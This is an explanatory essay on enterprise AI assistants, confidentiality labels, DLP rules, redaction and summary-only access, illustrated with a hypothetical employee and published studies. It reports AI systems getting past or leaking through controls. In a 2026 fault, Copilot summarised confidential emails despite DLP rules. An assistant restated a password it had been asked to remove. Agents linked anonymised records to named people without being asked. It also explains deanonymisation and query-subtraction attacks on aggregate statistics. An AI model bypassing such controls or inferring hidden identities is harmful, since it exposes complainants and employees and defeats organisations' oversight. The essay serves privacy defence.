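Dana can read the contract on screen in every row of this table. What her assistant can do varies:

| How the owner or administrator set it up | What the assistant can do for Dana |
|---|---|
| Microsoft: permission to read, no encryption | Quote and summarise it |
| Microsoft: a label that encrypts and grants VIEW without EXTRACT | Give her a link |
| Microsoft: a label without encryption, copying forbidden separately | Return its text in Copilot Chat |
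| Microsoft: copying forbidden by the library's settings | Summarise it while it stays in the library |
| Microsoft: the VIEW-only label, with the contract open in Edge | Use the open page, unless company policy prevents it |
| Google: viewer who may download, copy and print | Quote and summarise it |
| Google: downloading, copying and printing switched off | Nothing in Drive; unclear in Chrome |

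If the owner mainly wants to keep the text in the file, the best Microsoft option is the encrypting label combined with a DLP rule for Edge. Dana then has to follow the link and look for the clause herself, which takes a few minutes for one contract.

But the owner also wanted colleagues to check the terms, and asking the assistant about price rises is one way to do that. The ideal setting would let Dana ask such questions without letting her copy the text. EXTRACT can't separate the two, because Copilot needs that right to answer her, and granting it would also let her copy. Google's setting also combines them.

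### The cost of the strict rule

Some people will block their colleagues' assistants without noticing. Practical 365's *Some Information Security Considerations to Note Before Deployment Begins* points out that authors who set a file's permissions themselves may forget EXTRACT or not know about it. Whoever encrypts a file automatically has every right to it, so Copilot works normally for the author, who has no reason to suspect that colleagues get only a link.

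Other organisations withhold EXTRACT on purpose. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Changes Names for Sensitivity Label Permissions* (2024) reports that, because of Copilot, some have removed it from every permission level except Owner and Editor. This also blocks tasks that people did before they had an assistant. Without EXTRACT, the audience sees a black rectangle when a presenter shares the document in a Teams meeting, and an Excel user can't filter a spreadsheet.

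Microsoft offers an advanced label setting that keeps a file's text from Copilot but still lets people copy it. The setting stops Word, Excel and PowerPoint from sending the file's content to the services that analyse it. *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) explains that this also disables other services that need the content, including suggested replies in Outlook and text predictions in Word. Administrators can switch the setting on only by typing commands, because it isn't on the ordinary settings page. The article still recommends it for highly sensitive files, because confidential documents are not always stored on one site that an administrator can hide.

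The strict rule could do more harm to people who depend on software to read to them. PDF files posed this problem long before AI assistants. A screen reader, which turns text into speech for blind users, has to copy or extract the text first, so a ban on copying can stop it from working, as Adobe's *Accessibility issues, Document, Accessibility permission flag* warns. The PDF format originally had a single permission for both ordinary copying and screen readers. Later versions separated them, according to documentation from Nutrient, a PDF software company, so an author can forbid ordinary copying and still let a screen reader work.

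A PDF's author can still set permissions that cause problems for screen readers. PowerMapper's *PDF with doc security Screen reader compatibility*, a test last updated in December 2025, used a PDF that forbids copying for accessibility and found problems in 37 combinations of screen reader and browser. The screen reader NVDA had trouble with the file in Chrome but not in Firefox, so whether a blind employee could read it might depend on her browser.

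An older document-protection system from Oracle also had a separate accessibility right, but granting it turned off the file's protection against screen capture and against control by other programs. Owners therefore had to accept weaker security to let some people read the file at all.

The case for an exemption is stronger for screen readers than for assistants. A screen reader speaks the words as written to one listener and doesn't need to store them, while an assistant selects and rewords them and often stores the result. But some people need that selecting and rewording in order to read. A colleague of Dana's with severe dyslexia might be able to get through a forty-page contract only by asking questions about it. Under the strict rule, the assistant would send him a link to the contract instead of answering his questions.

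## Confidential labels and the difference between a person and a machine reading

Dana treats the "Confidential" label on an email as a request from the sender. She won't forward the message or talk about it in the lift. She doesn't wonder whether she may read it, because she is one of its six recipients.

Organisations now also use the label "Confidential" to instruct software. An administrator can write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that makes Copilot skip every item with a chosen label, without changing which people can open those items. Microsoft says that Copilot then doesn't access the item's content or use it in a response, though the item can still appear among the citations.

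A confidentiality label doesn't restrict Copilot by itself. Bertram (2026) warns in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that a file can be labeled "Highly Confidential" while no rule for Copilot checks for that label. Two companies can also put the same label on an email and mean different things, and a reader can't tell from the label which meaning applies.

### Why an access list can't express this

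Copilot searches under Dana's identity, so the access list applies to its request as if she had made it. If an administrator removes her access to the email, neither she nor Copilot can read it. To treat them differently, the list would need a separate entry for the assistant as a subject, or a separate operation such as "process with AI". The EXTRACT right is close to such an operation, but it also governs Dana's own copying. The DLP rule leaves the list unchanged and adds a condition based on which program makes the request. If Copilot requests an item with this label, the rule withholds the content.

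A newer control for external email clearly separates what people can read from what Copilot can use. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) explains that once an administrator switches it on, Copilot can't cite, summarise or draw on messages from external senders. Delivery, retention and users' own access stay the same, so an employee could read and reply to a customer's complaint that Copilot can't use in its answers. The control is off by default, and Microsoft has postponed its general release from January to June 2027.

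A company might want such a rule because it trusts Dana with a letter but doesn't want passages from it to turn up, reworded, in answers to unrelated questions. Microsoft presented the DLP rule for labelled files as a way to reduce "AI-related oversharing". The rule first covered Office files and PDFs in SharePoint. Microsoft extended it to email in mid-2025, but not to messages sent before 1 January 2025.

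### The fault of early 2026

In early 2026, Copilot Chat's "work" tab, which answers questions from an organisation's own content, summarised confidential emails in Sent Items and Drafts even where an administrator had correctly set up the email rule that should have prevented this. Other folders don't appear to have been affected, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

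Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. In advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February, Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue". The support portal of Britain's National Health Service was among those that reposted the notice, according to an extract from The Register in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February, and Microsoft expected to finish the work by its next update on 24 February. A spokesperson later described the fix as a worldwide configuration update.

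Office 365 for IT Pros tested the rule after the fix arrived, using a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. The article points out that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so Microsoft could easily have tested that folder before release.

*Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission*, from Office Watch, notes that Microsoft hasn't said how many customers the fault affected, although Office 365 for IT Pros learned from the advisory that its own organisation was among them. The starting date is also uncertain. Microsoft puts it in late January, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, but that is also when customers noticed the fault. Office 365 for IT Pros wondered whether the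 fault had always existed or a later change had introduced it. If it had always existed, it began in mid-2025, when the rule first covered email. The fault could therefore have lasted from about three weeks to about eight months.

The rule would still have worked on the copy of the email in Dana's inbox. The sender's copy was in Sent Items, where the sender's Copilot could summarise it. If Dana had replied with the original text below her reply, her own Sent Items would have held another copy. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* assumes that Copilot could use such threads in full, including the incoming messages.

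### "Already authorized"

Microsoft told ITPro and other outlets that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). Its spokesperson said access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected content.

The statement about access is probably true, and it matters. Someone who saw a headline about Copilot snooping might have feared that colleagues could read her drafts, but nothing suggests that they could. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026) says that some of the public reaction was overblown, and that Microsoft was slow to acknowledge the bug but then fixed it promptly.

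But the statement that nobody gained access to anything new would have been true even if the rule had failed for every folder and label, because Copilot retrieves only what its user may already open. The statement therefore doesn't show how extensive the failure was. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* makes a similar objection, that the question was whether the AI had authorisation, since nobody doubted that the user did.

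The reply would settle the matter if the rule existed only to control who sees a message and if every answer stayed with the person who asked for it, but we can't safely assume either. Suppose a manager emails a lawyer about a weak point in the company's position in a dispute and labels the message "Confidential". Two weeks later, she asks Copilot to draft an update for forty colleagues, and the draft includes a sentence about the weak point. She has permission to read the email, but her colleagues may not. She might catch the sentence, since she wrote the original, or she might skim the draft and send it. Copilot now gives the files it generates the highest label among their sources (Kusenberg, 2026, *Copilot Created the Document*), but the label doesn't keep the sentence out of the draft.

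She might also ask her question while sharing her screen in a meeting. Copilot would check only her permissions, but everyone in the meeting could read the answer.

The reply is least helpful to an organisation that has promised not to use AI on certain documents. A law firm may have assured a client, or a bank its regulator, that no AI tool will process certain correspondence. If Copilot summarises one of those letters, that breaks the promise, even if only the solicitor who wrote the letter reads the summary. Finding out whether this had happened would also take some work. Microsoft says its audit log records Copilot's searches but not the prompts or responses, which an organisation has to look up with other tools, such as the one for legal searches.

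These are harms the fault could have caused. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, warns of greater compliance and regulatory risk but reports no case of it. The reply is a decent answer to the charge that Copilot showed people each other's mail, but not to the complaint that a control customers relied on had stopped working.

### Where the label loses its meaning

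Microsoft fixed that fault, but a label can also lose its effect while the software works as designed.

A label on a team or SharePoint site doesn't cover everything inside it, though people may reasonably assume that it does. When Copilot summarises channel messages from a team labelled "Confidential", the answer in Copilot Chat shows no label. The DLP rule checks for a label on the file or email itself, so it probably won't block an unlabelled file on a confidential site. Copilot also doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats. A label on a meeting invitation applies to the body but not to the date, time or recipients, so Copilot can answer "What meetings do I have on Monday?" without showing the label.

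The advanced label setting that blocks content analysis in Word, Excel and PowerPoint has a different gap in Copilot Chat. Soon after launch, Practical 365's *New Sensitivity Label Setting Prevents Transmission of Data to Microsoft Content Services* (2024) found that Copilot Chat could still find and use the files. A later test in Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways* found that chat listed such files but didn't reveal their contents, though the article also quotes Microsoft's documentation that the content "remains available" to Copilot in Teams and chat. Microsoft has since widened the setting but, in *Use sensitivity labels to block all connected experiences that analyze content* (2026), promises only to block more services within the same three apps. A company that wants to keep a file out of chat shouldn't rely on this setting alone.

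Until spring 2026, the DLP rule also depended on where a file was stored. If Dana saved a confidential report to her laptop and opened it in Word, the rule no longer applied. The label was still on the file, but the software looked it up through the file's SharePoint or OneDrive address, which a local copy doesn't have. Office apps now pass the label on themselves, as Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) explains. DLP still doesn't scan the contents of files that users upload into a prompt.

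Some of Microsoft's own assistants follow different rules. Channel Agent answers questions inside a Teams channel, and administrators can't use a DLP rule to stop it from summarising labelled files. It checks the permissions of the person asking but not those of everyone else in the channel, so its answers can show people content they don't have permission to open, as a shared screen can. Microsoft gives the person asking a warning about this risk, and administrators can turn the agent off.

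Even when a rule works, a blocked file's title may reveal sensitive information if it appears among the citations. In an early test, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) found no trace of blocked files, but the later Project Bunny test produced an acknowledgement that the email existed. Labels have never protected titles, because people couldn't otherwise search for protected documents. The title may be the most sensitive part of a document, as in Practical 365's example of a title that includes the words "downsizing plan". The article recommends leaving such words out of titles.

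In July, Microsoft (2026) introduced a standard message that tells users when an organisation's policy has restricted some content. This is better than leaving them to think that Copilot is broken. But an employee who asks about redundancies and gets that message may infer that some are planned.

The biggest gap is probably the files that nobody has labelled. DLP software can recognise sensitive data such as social security numbers without a label, but for Copilot it applies this test only to what the user types. A rule can stop Dana from entering one social security number in a prompt, while Copilot can still use an unlabelled spreadsheet containing a thousand. Microsoft plans a control that will close part of this gap for Copilot Cowork. On 3 December, WindowsForum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) reported that Microsoft expects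 both the preview and the general release in January 2027. The control will exclude only files and emails that a system has already classified as sensitive, so Cowork will still be able to use a spreadsheet that no system has classified.

### Labels and other companies' assistants

The white paper in which Microsoft compared four assistants in May 2026 also tested how they treat its labels. The testers gave each one a link to the same SharePoint file and asked for a summary, and for the last row of this table they used add-ins with the file open in Excel:

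| Protection on the file | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, with a DLP rule against Copilot | Blocked | Had access | Had access | Had access |
| Label that encrypts, user may open the file | Had access | Did not decrypt it | Did not decrypt it | Did not decrypt it |
| Label that encrypts, with a DLP rule against Copilot | Blocked | Did not decrypt it | Did not decrypt it | Decrypted a "content preview" |
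| Label that encrypts, copying forbidden, file open | Blocked | Summarised it | Not applicable | Summarised it |

The testers had configured Microsoft's DLP policy to block Copilot, so it is unsurprising that the policy didn't block ChatGPT. Microsoft presents that result, shown in the top row, as a failure to honour the policy. The result still matters because whoever labelled the file probably wanted to keep it from assistants in general, and a label restricts only software built to obey it.

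Encryption worked better because an assistant can't summarise a file it can't decrypt, whether or not it checks labels. But it also blocked employees who were entitled to ask about the file. Once a user had opened the file in Excel, two of the add-ins could summarise it despite the ban on copying, much as Copilot in Edge can use a protected page in an open tab. Claude gave a preview of an encrypted file only when there was also a DLP rule against Copilot. An extra restriction can't plausibly have opened the file, and Microsoft doesn't explain the result.

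Microsoft chose the conditions for this comparison of its product with its competitors' and left out email, where Copilot's rule had failed three months earlier. The paper also says that all of Microsoft's labels and DLP policies are built in when data stays within Microsoft 365, but the company's documentation makes an exception for Channel Agent. The individual results are easier to trust than the general claim because anyone with the same subscriptions can check them. A company could repeat the tests in an afternoon with a dummy file, and should also test a confidential email in Sent Items.

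## Redaction when the missing words can be inferred

Someone in human resources deleted the complainant's name before sharing the complaint report. Unlike a label, deletion doesn't depend on software to enforce it. The name is no longer in the file, so no assistant can retrieve it from there.

But the aim was to keep readers from learning who complained, and deleting her name achieves that only if the rest of the report doesn't identify her. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) criticise the habit of judging a cleaned text by whether explicit identifiers remain, because subtler details can also identify people. The page alone doesn't show whether readers can still work out the deleted information, because that depends on what they already know and can look up.

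### A test with two probabilities

A redaction succeeds to the extent that a reader's probability for the hidden fact stays close to what it was before reading. Let *H* be the hidden fact, *K* everything else the reader knows or can look up, and *R* the redacted text. The test compares two probabilities:

prior = P(*H* | *K*)

posterior = P(*H* | *K*, *R*)

If they are equal, the text gives away nothing about *H*. The further apart they are, the worse the redaction.

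Dana's company has 400 staff, and suppose she has no idea who complained. Her prior for the real complainant is then 1/400, the same as for everybody else. The report still mentions that the complainant is a calibration technician, which fits 1 in 40 of the staff, and was travelling on 14 March, which fits 1 in 5. The number of people who fit both details is

400 × 1/40 × 1/5 = 2

Dana now thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the complaint came from the person who made it, 200 times the earlier probability, even though no name appears on the page. The other technician has a problem too, because readers will think there is an even chance that he complained.

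In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) use the same calculation to estimate how identifiable the writer of an online post is. They multiply a population by the probability that a given member has all the disclosed attributes. If the result is *k* people, the chance of picking the right one is 1/*k*. They measure uncertainty as log₂ *k*, because going from two candidates to one matters far more than going from 400 to 399. On that scale, Dana started with about 8.6 bits of uncertainty and has one bit left.

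Multiplying the two fractions assumes that the details are independent, meaning that technicians were as likely as anyone else to be travelling that day. If all ten technicians had gone to the same plant, the date would rule out none of them and the probability would be 1/10. If technicians hardly ever travel, the complainant may be the only one who was away, in which case the report identifies her. Zheng and colleagues found a language model making this mistake when it multiplied the rates of autism and social anxiety. Autistic people are considerably more likely to have social anxiety, so the model underestimated the size of the group. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) describes the details people disclose in free text as "statistically interdependent", which suggests that the assumption will often fail. Human resources doesn't need the assumption, because it can count the matching people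 using the staff list and travel records.

The calculation also treats both technicians as equally likely. A colleague who remembers one of them arguing with the manager mentioned in the report may be almost certain which technician it was.

That colleague has a larger *K* than Dana. Zheng and colleagues make a similar point about posts that fit only one person in the world. Such a post identifies the writer to someone who knows of the event and knows a person who matches, but not to everyone on the internet. Dana works in another building and couldn't name any of the technicians, but her assistant can search the staff directory, shared calendars and trip notices she is allowed to open, and may find both names after one question. None of those sources mentions the complaint, so without the report they would leave her probability at 1/400.

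### From public profiles to company files

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues published the best-known measurement of this kind of matching, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, in February 2026. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from accounts on Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers. They used a model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tried to match each profile with the right account among about 89,000.

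A language model summarised what each person's writing revealed about them. The system converted the summaries into embeddings and picked the 100 closest candidates. Two more models chose the most likely candidate and checked that choice. A confidence score determined whether the system named anyone.

With 1,000 candidates, the method found the right account for 68.3% of the people (its recall), and 90% of the matches it offered were correct (its precision). With all 89,000 candidates, recall fell only to 55.2%. The best method without a language model, which the researchers adapted from an earlier attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, had a recall of about 0.1%.

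The 68% is not a forecast for Dana's company, because it comes from people who linked their forum account to their CV and so weren't hiding. Lermen and colleagues accept that such people are probably easier to find than most. They argue that the precision should carry over better to other people, because a cautious system should not make more wrong guesses about them.

The complaint report also contains far fewer clues to a person's identity than years of forum posts. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users by the films they discussed. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people with one film in common between their two profiles and 48.1% for people with ten or more. Identifying people from official prose may be even harder. They cite a 2024 study in which models that easily identified people from Wikipedia text struggled with anonymised court decisions, though those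 models are now old.

A model is also unlikely to recognise a technician by her style. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, given only the text of some 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public, named the writer of 55%. But a related model, Opus 5.5, named the writer of fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing at all, a group that would include most employees of a manufacturing company. The models had no writing samples to compare, whereas a workplace assistant may have many of the technicians' emails. Those emails would help only if the report quoted the complainant, since human resources wrote the rest.

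Other differences make it easier to identify people in an office. A company has a short, complete list of candidates. Lermen and colleagues measured 82% recall with 100 candidates, compared with 68.3% with 1,000. Calendars and travel bookings are also more exact than what people write about themselves on LinkedIn.

Two studies of interviews that Anthropic had redacted and published suggest how much identifying someone depends on other records of their work. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists who had described their past research, and judged that their agent found nine. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 interviews, most with people in other kinds of work, and verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Neither study had the interviewees' true identities to check against, so both counts rest on the researchers' judgement. Scientists publish papers that an agent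 can find on the web, while most people's work leaves no such public record. Inside a company, nearly everyone's work leaves a record, and the assistant can search much of it.

### What redaction software leaves behind

Ordinary redaction software looks for names, places, organisations and other listed types of identifier. To test it, Wen and Li built interviews from the public details of real people and ran the software on 143 that at least one model had already identified. Afterwards, 85.3% of them could still be identified by at least one model. Because the sample included only interviews that had already been identified, this figure measures how often the software failed to prevent identification, not how identifiable interviews are in general. The software had changed only 0.42% of the characters. Models could still identify people from "ordinary phrasing", such as a role mentioned together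 with a project and a time span, and Dana's report has the same weakness.

In *RedacBench*, published in March, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) come closer to the test of two probabilities, because they check whether a reader can still infer a fact after redaction. They collected 514 texts, mostly emails from Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, and wrote 187 confidentiality policies to go with them. They then listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from the originals, including unstated ones. For instance, if a text mentioned that the writer had attended a meeting at a company, the list might include that the writer worked there. Each fact was either sensitive under a policy or harmless.

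When eleven language models redacted the texts by only blanking out words and phrases, they removed between 35.9% and 51.6% of the sensitive facts, depending on the model, so a reader could still infer about half or more. Rewriting the text worked better. The most thorough run, two rounds of rewriting by GPT-5-mini, removed 80.9% of the sensitive facts but kept only 37.6% of the harmless ones.

Stronger models have come out since, and some of them would probably do better. The measurement may also overstate how well redaction worked, because the model that judged what a reader could infer was small, gave only yes-or-no answers, and had no staff directory or calendar. But it may have memorized some of the Enron emails in training, which would make redaction look less effective than it was.

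The complaint report illustrates the trade-off between hiding and keeping facts. Human resources could change "calibration technician" to "a member of the operations staff", which fits 1 in 4 people, and "14 March" to "earlier this year", which fits everyone. That leaves 100 candidates, so the probability of picking the right one is 1/100. But if the complaint was that a manager sent technicians on trips at a day's notice, the new version no longer explains what happened, which readers were supposed to learn.

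### What people can't agree to remove

A similarly named benchmark, *RedactionBench*, published in June, covers what a redactor should remove. Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) marked up 200 documents, such as medical notes, leases and bank statements. They sorted the contents into items that a redactor must always remove, text that is safe to leave, and items whose sensitivity depends on the context. For example, a phone number is harmless in a public directory but may be sensitive in a medical record.

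They then asked 85 people in the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to redact parts of some of the documents. Participants removed 89.4% of the items in the "always" group and left 94.1% of the safe text alone. They removed 47.7% of the items that depend on context.

That last figure seems to reflect a split between participants more than everyone removing about half of these items. Some participants removed nearly all the context-dependent items and others hardly any. They still agreed on some. Two participants chosen at random would disagree about such an item 33% of the time, compared with 18% for items that a redactor must always remove.

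An automatic rule must either redact the travel date or leave it in, and a large share of sensible people will disagree with either choice. More training examples won't resolve this if they come from the same divided population, and a majority vote would only hide the split. The rule could reasonably handle bank details and passwords by itself, but for the travel date somebody has to specify *K*, meaning who will read the report and what they can look up. The person in human resources may know this, but she would have to supply it to the software.

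On the documents from the human study, leading models averaged 0.81 on the benchmark's scale, above the 0.77 for the participants' pooled choices. But in most documents, removing or leaving in a context-dependent item does not affect the score. The technician's job and her travel date would probably both count as context-dependent, so a model could leave them in and still get full marks. Brynjólfsson and colleagues also assume that the reader cannot gather more information from outside sources, but Dana can do so with her assistant.

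### Signs of the edit

Human resources may ask an assistant to redact the report, but the edit can leave evidence of what was removed. In *Nothing to See Here* (September 2026), Zhang, Jiang and Zhang studied what happens when a user asks a model to remove something from a draft meant for someone else. In one real conversation, a user who was about to send some code asked the assistant to remove a password from it. The assistant deleted the password, then repeated it in a comment explaining the deletion.

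The researchers call such statements revision traces. They found 26,753 revision requests in three public collections of conversations, and 8.8% of the replies contained a trace. Many of those requests were for changes such as reformatting. When users in the largest collection asked to have something removed, 36.8% of the replies contained a trace.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 tasks to measure how much the traces reveal. The tasks included messages to coworkers, research briefs and summaries for outside readers. In the main version, the user asked for an item and later withdrew it. Six models did each task both in a chat and as agents working with files. Another model then tried to recover the withdrawn item from the finished reply alone.

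| After the user withdrew an item | In a chat | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reply mentions the edit | 56.9% | 50.3% |
| The document itself mentions it | 4.6% | 13.8% |
| Reader recovers the item | 13.7% | 13.4% |

Most traces were in the remarks before or after the document. Someone who copies only the document leaves those out, but an agent that sends its whole reply passes them on to the recipient.

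The traces did reveal the items. When the researchers deleted the sentences containing them, the number of replies from which the reader recovered the item fell from 303 to 24 out of 1,239. Deleting an unrelated sentence of similar length only reduced it to 293. The drafting history also mattered. The reader recovered the item from 14.7% of replies when the user had asked for it first, compared with about 4% to 6% in matched tasks where the user had only told the model to leave it out. Starting a fresh draft with the right instructions therefore seems safer than correcting an old one.

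The share of replies with traces fell from about 60% to 36.4% when the model was warned that the recipient would see its entire reply, and to 27.5% when it was told to return only the document, with no notes. A filter that deleted suspicious sentences cut recovery to 1.3% in chats and 3.1% for agents. But the filter relied on the benchmark's list of what to hide, and in practice human resources would have to supply such a list.

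A trace can matter even if nobody can recover the deleted words from it alone. Suppose the cleaned report ends with "I have removed her name as requested." If the other of the two technicians is a man, the probability that the name was Dana's rises from 1/2 to 1. Even a black bar or a placeholder has some effect. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) warns that visible redaction marks show readers that a document is sensitive and may attract more attempts to work out what is missing.

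### Could people always work it out?

A determined colleague could always have checked who was travelling on 14 March, and investigators and journalists have long worked out missing names from context. Lermen and colleagues write that their models use the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise, but that the cost has changed. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that anonymised records used to be safe because identifying people was expensive, not because it was impossible.

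Models may also be better than many people at this kind of inference. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) gave people and a language model the same titles and abstracts, each with five possible authors from the same field. The people spread their guesses widely, while the model narrowed down the candidates more effectively and more often kept the real author on its shortlist. Still, the sceptic is right about the readers who matter most to the complainant. The manager she complained about was there, so deleting her name probably never hid her from him.

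The redaction did hide her from almost everyone else, because they had no reason to spend an afternoon working out who she was. In the terms of the test, an easier search means more readers will check every source, though the probability they would reach after doing so stays the same. Human resources could once judge a redaction by what a busy colleague would notice, but with an assistant that colleague can get much closer to what an investigator would find. This is also a loss of practical obscurity, but for a fact that isn't written in any file Dana can open.

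AI agents also make it practical to try to infer the names in many reports. Suppose the company's library holds 60 redacted reports and a person needs three hours to work out each name. Working out all 60 would take 180 hours, more than a month of full-time work, which even a colleague with a grudge is unlikely to put in. The agent that Lermen and colleagues used cost $1 to $4 per person, so 60 attempts would cost at most $240 at that price.

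An assistant may also make the connection when nobody asked for it, whereas a human investigator has to decide to investigate. Ko and colleagues gave AI agents one set of anonymised records and one with names, with exactly one person matching between them. Even when they presented the task as ordinary analysis and didn't ask for an identification, Claude 4.5 linked the right person in 16 of 20 cases. The researchers designed the records to be linkable, so the rate would presumably be lower with real files. But Dana might ask for a summary of recent problems with business travel and get the complaint and the technician's name in the same paragraph.

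The company could instruct its assistant never to identify anyone. In tests by Wen and Li, such an instruction cut correct identifications from 75.1% to 21.6%, more than any change to the text did. But 58% of the answers that then withheld a name still described the person, with details such as occupation and employer. A colleague who knows the technicians could work out the name from those details.

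Old reports are the most exposed, because the people who redacted them were thinking of readers without assistants. Human resources could test the reports still in the library by logging in with an ordinary employee's permissions and asking the assistant who made each complaint. It could then take down any report for which the assistant gives the right name or a very short list of names, though it can't recall copies that people have already saved.

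## Summary-only access and what summaries give away

Dana is allowed to see only the averages from her company's pay survey. The salaries behind them are still in a database she can't open, unlike the complainant's name, which human resources deleted from the complaint report.

Summary-only access lets someone see a summary of information without seeing the information itself. It takes two forms. In the first, the summary combines many records or responses, such as Dana's averages or a list of the main themes in 300 survey comments. InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* describes ordinary databases that hold individual entries but give some users only statistics. In the second, the summary covers a single document whose full text the owner withholds. For example, a company's directors might give staff a one-page summary of a consultant's sixty-page report on its factories.

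An access list can't limit someone to a summary of a document. It either lets Dana open the consultant's report or keeps her out, so the directors had to write a separate summary and share that. An assistant that answered her questions from the full report would need more access than she has, and Copilot doesn't normally get that extra access.

### What a fixed summary protected

The directors checked every sentence of the one-page summary, and everyone gets the same page. Dana learns nothing more by rereading it. If it doesn't mention repair costs, she has to ask a person, who may wonder why she wants to know.

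Now suppose the directors replace the page with an assistant that can read the whole report and has instructions to give only summaries. They can't check its answers in advance, because they don't know what people will ask. As with the price cap in the supplier contract, a series of vague answers can add up to an exact one. If Dana knows that the report puts repairs at less than a million, she can ask whether the figure is above 500,000, and then halve the range with every yes or no. After ten answers, the remaining range is

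1,000,000 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 977

wide. Forbidding the assistant to state figures wouldn't help, since the figures are all in her questions.

In Viva Glint, Microsoft's staff survey tool, managers can already ask Copilot open-ended questions about employees' comments. They can use ready-made prompts or write their own, as often as they need, and Copilot summarises up to 8,000 comments. Managers can also read the comments word for word, so this isn't summary-only access, but a company could easily want the same feature for people who aren't allowed to read them. The main safeguard is a minimum group size. Copilot gives no answer if there are fewer comments than the survey's confidentiality threshold, and it leaves out topics that too few people raised.

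### Subtracting one permitted average from another

A minimum group size would not have protected a colleague who left Dana's department. In March, the pay survey covered ten people there, with an average salary of 52,000. One of them left, and in April the average for the remaining nine was 50,000. If nobody else's pay changed, the leaver earned

(10 × 52,000) − (9 × 50,000) = 520,000 − 450,000 = 70,000

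Both groups meet the five-person minimum, so Dana is allowed to see both averages. Even if she doesn't do the subtraction herself, she might ask the assistant why average pay fell, and a helpful answer could include the salary of the person who left.

Rounding makes the result less exact. If the survey rounds averages to the nearest thousand, the first total could be anything from 515,000 to 525,000 and the second from 445,500 to 454,500. The leaver's salary was therefore between 60,500 and 79,500, which still shows that it was well above average.

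In the 1970s, computer scientists worked out how much such subtraction can reveal. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979), which built on earlier work by Schlörer, uses an invented database of twelve staff and students at a university's college of mathematical sciences. The database doesn't give totals for fewer than two people or more than ten. Suppose someone wants the salary of Dodd, the only woman who is a professor of computer science. The database doesn't give a total for Dodd alone, but it does give the total salary of all the women ($90,000) and of all the women except computer science professors ($75,000). The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

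That method needs a new pair of groups for each target. Denning and colleagues also found a version in which one split of the database, which they called a general tracker, works for everybody. Divide the twelve people into men and women, add Dodd to each half, and subtract the total for everyone:

(men and Dodd) + (women and Dodd) − everyone = Dodd

119,000 + 90,000 − 194,000 = 15,000

Dodd is already among the women, so adding her there changes nothing. The two halves together count her twice and everyone else once.

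Raising the minimum group size doesn't help much. With *n* people in the database and a minimum of *k*, the method works if one side of the split has between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members. In Dana's company of 400, a minimum of 50 wouldn't stop her if she could ask about a group of 100 to 300 people, such as everyone at head office, and then about the same group plus one person. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics without making the individual records secure.

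Ordinary access control can't detect the problem because, as Dobkin, Jones and Lipton observed in *Secure Databases* (1979), even sophisticated mechanisms "have no notion of a history of information already given out". Tallam's access decision function has the same gap.

Survey companies guard against simple subtraction. According to Microsoft's *Understanding Viva Glint confidentiality*, when a group is too small to show, the software may also hide the next smallest group, so that nobody can guess the missing score "using simple math". Qualtrics' *Confidentiality Overview (EX)* describes an optional check that hides the smaller of two teams if the difference between them is too small. But a check that compares teams within one set of results wouldn't catch Dana's subtraction, because her two averages come from different months. The software would have to compare April's results with everything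 it had already published.

Another defence is to make every answer slightly wrong. In 2003, Dinur and Nissim showed that this can fail too. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* explains that someone who gets noisy answers to a modestly large number of simple questions can recover secret information about nearly everyone in a dataset. Preventing this requires larger errors or fewer questions. A textbook quoted in the article treats it as a fundamental law that a system will give away private information if it answers too many questions too precisely, and an assistant makes it easy to ask many questions.

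### When a summary repeats someone's words

Summaries of text can expose people directly, because they may repeat what somebody wrote. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in many of 3,000 artificial conversations. Mehta then grouped the conversations by topic and produced a summary of each group that quoted examples. Of the 52 groups that contained planted strings, 50 had at least one in their summary.

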